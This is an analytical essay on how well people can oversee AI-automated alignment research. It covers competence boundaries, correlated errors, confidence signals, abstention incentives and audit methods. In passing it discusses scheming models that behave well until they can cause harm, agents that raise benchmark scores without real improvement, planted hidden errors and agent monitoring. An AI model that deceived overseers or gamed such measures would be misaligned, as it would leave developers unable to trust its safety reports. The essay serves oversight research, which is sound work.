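*Optimisation pressure* is the best supported. Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't, and the earlier experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback found an effect of this kind.

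Agents may also make *alien mistakes*, which a reviewer does not think to look for. An agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. But a strange error can be easier to notice. Parents lost more trust in a chatbot after odd mistakes than after reasonable ones, and a model's errors overlap less with people's errors than with another model's. It is unclear whether alien mistakes make human review worse on balance.

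Research by copies of an AI agent is likely to be more correlated than research by separate human laboratories, because the copies share the same weights, training and data, while the laboratories at least employ different people. AI reviewers of the same paper repeated each other's criticisms much more often than human reviewers did, which suggests that research produced by AI systems would also be more correlated.

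A larger volume of research gives reviewers less time for each result and creates more hidden connections between results. It also makes early mistakes more harmful. If agents begin to design the measures of alignment as well as trying to score well on them, a flaw in one measure will affect all the work that uses it.

The last reason is that a solution for a superhuman system may rest on *arguments people cannot follow*, perhaps because it uses unfamiliar concepts. Reviewers could then only accept or reject it on trust. This reason is the most speculative of the five, and it matters only once agents are much more capable than human researchers.

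### Whether later work would correct the errors

Science has usually recovered from bad judgement because later work corrects it. For example, experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 ended belief in the aether. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and journals have left some errors in print for decades. But a field can make progress even when many of its papers are wrong.

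Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment lacks a safe way to learn from failure. People find out that an assessment was too optimistic from what the system does after deployment, and by then the damage may be permanent. This reply is strong for a system that could cause a catastrophe and would behave well until it had the chance, but weaker for today's systems, which often fail in minor, visible ways. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions appear in their written reasoning or their behavior is obviously deceptive. Whether lessons from these failures apply to the next generation of models depends on how much those models resemble current ones.

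Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about empirical alignment research. Much of it looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, so Carlsmith expects them to evaluate this work fairly well too. This is more reassuring about judging a single experiment than about judging what a hundred experiments together imply for a new system.

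Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating its own research relied partly on a staff survey, which Bowkis and colleagues mention as an informal way to put an assessment together. In an outside review published that May, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before full automation.

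After Anthropic's next report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These cases count against the idea that a flawed assessment will fool everyone. However, METR had access to private data for the later review, which came out in November, almost four months after mid-July. A correction that takes that long cannot prevent a deployment in the meantime.

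### What a proof checker can replace

Some results can be checked without anyone judging whether the reasoning is convincing. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that confirms that each step of a proof, written in a formal language, follows logically from what came before, regardless of the proof's length or author. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a certain logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a machine-checked Lean proof.

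Proof checking is the clearest exception to the claim that people oversee AI badly beyond what it can reliably do. When a theorem is too hard for a model, most of its proofs may be wrong, but the checker rejects them. The miss rate for faulty reasoning stays close to zero at every level of difficulty, so the undetected-error rate, u, does too.

People still have to check that the formal statement is the right one. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI had a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Two months later, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force, which Terence Tao discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). A checker can confirm both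 proofs, but it cannot determine which theorem applies to the fluid a physicist is studying. Reading a statement is much easier than reading its proof, though, and many experts can examine the same few lines.

Researchers could settle the main question in alignment this way only if they formally defined what it means for a trained network not to be scheming. Judging whether that definition was correct would itself be a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Other research tasks have weaker checks, and some have no check that gives an answer in time.

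| Research task | Available check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the right one |
| Writing code for an experiment | Tests and repeated runs | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Predicting an experiment's result | The result itself | Whether the experiment was worth doing |
| Reducing a known fault in a model | Benchmarks chosen in advance | Whether a better score means better behaviour in use |
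| Choosing a research direction | Later progress, perhaps years away | Whether the direction is promising now |
| Inferring from tests that a new agent is safe | None before deployment | Nearly everything |
| Combining evidence into a safety assessment | None before deployment | Which findings could be wrong together |

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) concerns the middle of this table. It describes agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that retrain a model to reduce one fault at a time, such as deception, flattery or obeying users who try to get round its safety rules. Benchmarks chosen in advance measure whether a fix works, and the paper contrasts this with the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. The paper therefore narrows their argument but doesn't refute it, because an agent could still raise a score for honesty without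 making the model more honest in situations the benchmark leaves out.

### How much research AI already does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means the AI did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

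The estimate depends on AI judgement. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI had done them, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. If Claude misjudges who led a piece of work, both steps could contain the same bias.

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. An automated system screened every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. IT之家 adds that another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. These systems look for dangerous actions, so their figures don't measure how many research errors get through, but they show how little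 of the agents' work people can read.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can do little about this, because evidence on the subject comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out.

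Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it shows that AI speeds up progress on crisp tasks. If safety assessments don't speed up as much, there will be less time to make the fuzzy judgements about each new generation of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress takes roughly a tenfold increase in researchers' output, since progress also depends on computing power, which AI has not increased as much. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, about twelvefold, but METR's criticism of the earlier survey is a reason to give it little weight. If output did grow tenfold and people read no faster, a reviewer could spend only a tenth as long on each result.

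For now, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. So people probably still make most of the difficult judgements. But agents have begun to do some of this work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The task is fuzzy, so the score is only as reliable as the judgement of which step was better.

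### Training on easier tasks

One way to get reliable agents is to train them on tasks people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks people can't check. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and then design a new experiment to find out whether a model is honest.

An agent could do the first task perfectly without being any good at the second, even though the two look similar. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. AI's skill at writing doesn't show that the approach works either, because people can judge writing well enough to train models on it directly, even though it is fuzzy.

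Reviewers make the same inference when they trust an AI on hard tasks because it did well on easier ones. The jagged frontier makes that inference unreliable, and a developer who cannot judge the harder task cannot discover that it was wrong. Researchers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to evaluate the harder task, which is the original problem of oversight.

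### Breaking the judgement into parts

Scalable oversight methods often divide a hard question into easier ones that people can answer. Some of those questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the new agent. Bowkis and colleagues think that dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often the parts are easier to judge in alignment research.

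A task can be hard to get right even when each of its parts is easy. Suppose an assessment is sound only if 20 judgements are all right, and people get each one right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all 20 are right only about 36% of the time. Correlated mistakes would raise that figure, because they would be concentrated in fewer assessments. In the example of the ten papers, correlation did harm because each paper was supposed to compensate for the others' weaknesses. An oversight method therefore has to account for how the parts depend on each other as well as whether each is right.

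Existing methods do not handle this well. Debate usually treats a claim as the conclusion of a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that may all be wrong for the same reason. People in the debate trials described earlier only had to choose between two specific answers, which is much simpler than estimating the chance that a system is scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. Another agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from those studies alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would be used to measure the studies' quality. People would have less to read, but if all the original research rested on the same false assumption, studies that condensed it faithfully would too.

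### What this means for the competence boundary

In most experiments on oversight, the researchers know the right answers, so they can see where a model starts to fail. On a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, nobody can reliably measure the error rate, because that requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Reviewers therefore cannot respond to more frequent errors by becoming stricter, as the informed reviewer did in the signal-detection example, and u may keep rising.

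The argument therefore gives a reason to expect weak oversight beyond the boundary, but mostly a reason to expect the weakest oversight far beyond it, where people's judgement is poorest. Optimisation pressure might make oversight weakest just beyond the boundary, but only if that pressure weakens further out, and nothing in the argument implies that it does. The argument also suggests that difficulty is the wrong scale for some comparisons, since a very hard theorem with a machine-checked proof may be safer to accept than a fairly easy judgement about what an honesty test means.

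Bowkis and colleagues report no experiment, so they do not measure how many errors people miss in alignment research or compare AI-generated research with human research of the same kind. They propose starting with tasks that experts can judge but other people cannot, so that the experts' answers show when the others are wrong. Researchers could also take projects completed after an agent's training data ends and check whether people working with the agent reach the right conclusions. In another proposed test, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team looks for them with AI help.

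If researchers sorted the tasks by how well the agent did them alone, such tests could show whether overseers miss problems most often on tasks just beyond what it can reliably do. The tests would still require someone to know the right answers, and people may not learn whether a new, more capable agent is scheming until after the company has deployed it.

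## Ways to signal where a model stops being reliable

Reviewers could use their time better if something warned them which outputs were likely to be wrong, so they knew when to be stricter. Without a warning, they can only check everything equally or guess from how hard a task looks, which is a poor guide because of the jagged frontier.

A useful warning marks a large share of the wrong outputs, but not so many right ones that reviewers learn to ignore it. It has to keep working on unfamiliar and unusually hard tasks, where reviewers need it most. Even then, it helps only if reviewers check the marked outputs more carefully and still check the others.

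### Finding hard tasks is easier than finding errors

A calibrated confidence score can fail to pick out errors even when it varies from question to question. Suppose a model gets 98% of 500 easy questions right and 60% of 500 hard ones. Its confidence score is 98% for every easy answer and 60% for every hard one, which matches its accuracy on each set. Of its 210 errors, 200 are on the hard questions, but those 200 wrong answers have the same score as the 300 right ones.

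This score has an AUROC of about 0.79 over all 1,000 answers, but 0.5, no better than chance, among the hard answers alone. A reviewer can use it to find the competence boundary and decide which set of answers to check, but not to decide which of the hard answers to reject.

Real predictors can have the same weakness. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examined AI agents that attempted the same tasks repeatedly. A predictor that used only task difficulty reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 when all the tasks were pooled, but it was at chance in distinguishing failed from successful runs of a single task. Someone could use it to decide which tasks need more computing power, but not whether to interrupt a particular run.

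Even if a score separates right from wrong answers, using it to withhold doubtful answers may mean losing many right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model is wrong 25% of the time and has a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still withholds about 28% of them, and the loss becomes negligible only at around 0.95.

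### Stated confidence

The simplest signal is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, none among the newest. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death, given the person's sex and current age. The models also gave the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real chance from official life tables. For the one-year margin, the models gave a 34.2% chance on average, but the real chance was 9.6%. They were underconfident on the easiest questions.

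People show the same *hard-easy effect*. The simplest explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it falls too little as questions get harder. In reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, overconfidence rose with difficulty less than a quarter as steeply as in ordinary chat models.

A stated confidence of 34% would still make most readers cautious. Stated confidence can be much more misleading in research. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the mathematical study of curved shapes. The model had to estimate its chance of settling each one at 50% or higher. The researchers then removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated.

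| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's average estimate of its chance of solving a conjecture was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of them. Its estimates were still useful for choosing between problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. These figures are imprecise because there were only nine successes, five of which came from two groups of closely linked problems.

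The model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. One problem it rated at 90% came down to a set of inequalities it could not prove. People worry that human reviewers will make a similar error, judging work nearly finished when the hard part remains. The researchers had the solutions formalised in Lean, so the model's overconfidence wasted effort but did not let false proofs through.

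A more capable model does not necessarily give better warnings. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Even if a model's confidence partly distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, it may not be good enough to act on, as Shi and colleagues' failed attempts to route questions between people and models show.

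### Agreement across repeated answers

A model that is unsure often gives different answers when someone repeats the question, so agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined to answer. The published scores imply these results:

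| Model | Right and wrong without the check | Right and wrong with the check | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 28% | 61% and 9% | 72%, rising to 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 44% | 42% and 14% | 53%, rising to 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 47% | 36% and 15% | 51%, rising to 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 30% | 34% and 20% | 55%, rising to 63% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models. It removed only a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which declined a third of the questions even without the check. The model presumably makes most of the remaining errors consistently.

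This method works poorly on errors that a model repeats in every answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues collected 15 answers to each question. A detector that measures how much the answers differ in meaning had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between answers, but only 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on errors that the model repeated every time. Larger models did not make fewer of these repeated errors.

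Althoubi's own experiment suggests that reasoning makes the problem worse. It compared the open model Qwen3's answers with and without a written chain of reasoning. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the larger of two versions gave matching wrong answers to the same problem more often with reasoning: two wrong answers matched 49% of the time, up from 30% without it. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons across five sets of problems. It also made the model wrong less often, so a user might see fewer errors but have more trouble spotting those that remained.

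When a problem is beyond what a model can reliably do, agreement among its answers can be misleading. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. The most common answer in a hundred attempts will almost certainly be wrong, so a single attempt is more likely to be right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that taking a majority vote lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it tested.

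*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had not measured what share of all errors occurs among the answers that agree. If a reviewer checks only the disagreements, the miss rate, m, is at least that share.

### Scores read from inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes many internal numbers called activations. Researchers can record these after the model has read a question but before it writes anything, and train a simple formula, called a *probe*, to predict from them whether the answer will be right. The probe does not rely on the model's stated confidence, so overconfident wording does not directly affect the prediction.

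In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several open models. They compared three levels of reasoning effort for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy rose from 86.6% at the lowest level to 92.0% at the highest, while the AUROC of the simplest probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so some of the information was still in the activations but harder to extract. This may be because the outcome of a long calculation depends on steps the model has not yet taken when the researchers record the activations.

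The probes also predicted how hard students had found a competition problem (correlation of at least 0.83) better than how often the model would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). Reviewers already have some idea of what people find hard, and need help with tasks where that idea is a poor guide to what the model can do. However, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the human difficulty ratings did.

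Probes seem less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found that a probe trained on trivia questions also worked on other factual questions, but was close to chance on school arithmetic problems. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained probes to recognise valid reasoning. They were accurate on ordinary cases, but at or below chance when the model had been fooled. A probe with good average accuracy could therefore miss exactly the errors that the model would miss.

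### Predicting difficulty before the model starts

A predictor can also use a description of the task instead of signals from the model's answer. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduced one such system, Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe).

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a way to predict whether a model will succeed at a task before it tries. Researchers use written rubrics to rate tasks on several scales, according to the knowledge and kinds of thinking each task requires. They run the model on many rated tasks and relate its successes and failures to the ratings. They can then rate a new task and predict whether the model will succeed at it.

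This approach suits a jagged frontier better than a single scale of difficulty does, because two tasks that look equally hard to people can have different profiles. A reviewer could also see from the profile why the model was likely to fail, for example because the task required an unusual amount of specialist knowledge, and concentrate on that part of the output.

The ratings depend on having the right information about the task. For coding agents, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) found that the existing code, the tests and a reference solution all improved predictions of success over the written problem alone. Someone with a new problem usually has the existing code but not a reference solution, so the predictor would have less information in ordinary use than on a benchmark.

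*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found that predictors could have a high AUROC for individual results even when they estimated task difficulty badly. This could happen if the data include both strong and weak models, since a predictor can score well by recognising which models are strong. That would not help a reviewer who uses only one model.

Difficulty predictors are most useful for deciding which tasks to give a model and which to check closely. They cannot separate a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. They also need many earlier tasks with known outcomes, which do not exist for the fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks in alignment research.

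### Why models guess

Declining to answer would be a model's most direct warning, because the reviewer would never receive the doubtful answer. But common tests of AI discourage it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

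For example, suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 20% chance of being right on each of the others. If it guesses on those, it scores 68 on average and makes 32 errors. If it declines to answer them, it scores 60 and makes none. Developers who choose the higher-scoring model will choose the one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers this way.

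Their proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Declining still scores zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
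|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a threshold of 75%, the model that guesses on all 40 doubtful questions would score −28 instead of 68, while the one that declines to answer them would still score 60. Users can also set the threshold to suit the stakes, perhaps 0% for brainstorming and 99% for checking a drug dose.

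### Whether models follow the rule

Stating the rule does not ensure that models follow it. In a 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined more questions as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to penalties. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, and the models almost never declined to answer, even at the highest penalty. The models' stated confidence was still of some use, because when the researchers ignored the models' own decisions and withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold, all ten models scored better on a very hard set of expert questions. GPT-5-mini's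 average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Every model still scored below zero because the models were too confident in many wrong answers.

A high rate of abstention can be misleading too. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the wording, but they barely responded to the threshold, even when Moon stated the probability that their answer was right.

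Applying the threshold outside the model guarantees that the model answers fewer questions as the threshold rises. But this requires first converting the model's scores into real probabilities, using questions with known answers. When Moon did this with one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 75% than adding the line about abstaining. Tasks past the boundary probably differ more from familiar tasks than one set of trivia questions differs from another.

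### What users make of a warning

A signal inside the system doesn't help reviewers who never see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the models' answers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

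The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 or 0.60 for the participants. In the signal-detection model, the participants' scores correspond to a sensitivity, d′, of about 0.3, compared with 1.5 for the reviewer in the worked example. Participants also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell which answers were right.

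In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the researchers selected only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

However, the participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Few of them had specialist knowledge, so learning that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one. In the experiments that asked for an answer, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. For reviewers like these, a warning is useful only if they can decline to rely on the answer or pass it to an expert.

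Yona and colleagues argue that models should express doubt in this way more often, because abstaining would lose answers that hedging keeps. They add that the doubt has to vary from answer to answer, since readers learn nothing from a model that hedges everything. Hedging can't help when a model is confident and wrong, as with errors it repeats every time.

Showing a confidence score beside a full answer may not make people more cautious. In one round of Jain and colleagues' experiment, people did worse with this display than without help, perhaps because they paid more attention to the AI's argument than to the score.

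Another option is a *prediction set*, a list of possible answers that includes the right one a chosen share of the time. A long list signals doubt without suggesting a single answer. But the usual guarantee holds only on average across all tasks. If 80% of tasks are easy and the list includes the right answer for 97% of those, it can reach 90% overall while including the right answer for only 62% of the hard ones.

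Including the right answer may not be enough either, since participants in Shi and colleagues' study often chose a wrong candidate even when the right one was on the list. The candidates came with reasons, so a list without reasons might mislead people less.

Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the AI's. This limited the damage from wrong scores in Dong and colleagues' experiment with experienced teachers, but not in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, where people knew too little to have much reason to stick to their first answers. Deciding first seems to protect people who can judge the task themselves, but it takes up the time that the AI was supposed to save.

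### When a flag makes reviewers relax

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers miss half of the errors. The organisation then adds a flag that marks 60 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the right ones. Reviewers check the flagged outputs closely and miss only 20% of the errors there, but they check the rest less carefully and miss 90% of the errors in that group.

| | Outputs | Wrong | Miss rate (m) | Errors accepted |
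|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the flag | 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| With the flag: flagged | 150 | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| With the flag: not flagged | 850 | 40 | 90% | 36 |

With the flag, 48 errors remain instead of 50, even though its AUROC of 0.75 is about as good as that of many of the signals above. If reviewers had kept catching half of the unflagged errors, only 32 would have remained.

The flag could still be worthwhile, because reviewers look closely at only 150 outputs instead of 1,000. But the margin for error is small. If reviewers behave the same way, the flag has to mark at least 58 of the 100 errors to do any good. If it marks only 40 on harder tasks, where confidence signals tend to get worse, 62 errors remain and the flag has weakened oversight on the tasks where the organisation was relying on it.

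Reviewers who relax when an output isn't flagged may be acting reasonably. Only about 5% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, compared with 10% of all outputs, so each check is less likely to find an error. A better flag would strengthen this effect. If it marked 70 errors, about 3.6% of the unflagged outputs would be wrong, which is below the 4% needed to justify a $20 check in the earlier example. A sensible worker would then stop checking those outputs and miss all 30 errors among them.

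### Measuring the miss rate directly

An organisation can measure m directly by planting known errors, which also shows which kinds of error reviewers miss. It cannot tell from the quality of a flag whether reviewers are missing fewer errors.

Planting enough errors to measure how often reviewers miss them takes a lot of work. If reviewers miss 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points. Measuring the miss rate that precisely for tasks inside the boundary, just past it and far beyond it would take about 300 planted errors. Someone has to write each one, make it resemble the model's own errors, and ensure that nobody uses the output if the reviewer accepts it.

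A rough calculation shows how much planted errors could change reviewers' behaviour, as Bainbridge's objection implies. If 2% of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the organisation replaces 100 outputs with faulty ones, the error rate rises to about 12%. If the informed reviewer in the signal-detection example noticed the higher error rate, their miss rate would fall from 97% to about 72%, and the organisation would overestimate how good its oversight normally is. Planting ten errors per thousand outputs would change reviewers' behaviour less, but collecting 100 results would take ten times as long, and by then the organisation may have switched to a new model with a different boundary.

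Random audits avoid this problem because they use the model's own errors. An expert rechecks a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted. Suppose reviewers accept 900 of 1,000 outputs and reject 100, of which 55 were wrong. An expert audits 200 of the accepted outputs and finds 10 errors, which suggests about 45 errors among all 900. Reviewers therefore missed about 45 of roughly 100 total errors, so m is about 45%.

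The estimate is rough because finding 10 errors in 200 outputs is consistent with a true rate of about 2.4% to 9%, which puts m between 28% and 60%. Narrowing the range takes more audits, and each must be more thorough than the original review. If an audit takes an expert two hours, 200 audits take 400 hours. Finding each error takes the most time where the model is reliable, because the expert must check many good outputs to find a few bad ones.

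In the flag example, 36 of the 48 remaining errors were in unflagged outputs, so auditors who checked only flagged outputs would save time but miss most of these errors. A better plan is to audit a larger share of the flagged outputs and a smaller random share of the others, and to allow for the different sampling rates when estimating the total. Even a well-designed audit finds only the errors the auditor can recognise, so on a fuzzy task the measured miss rate may be too low.
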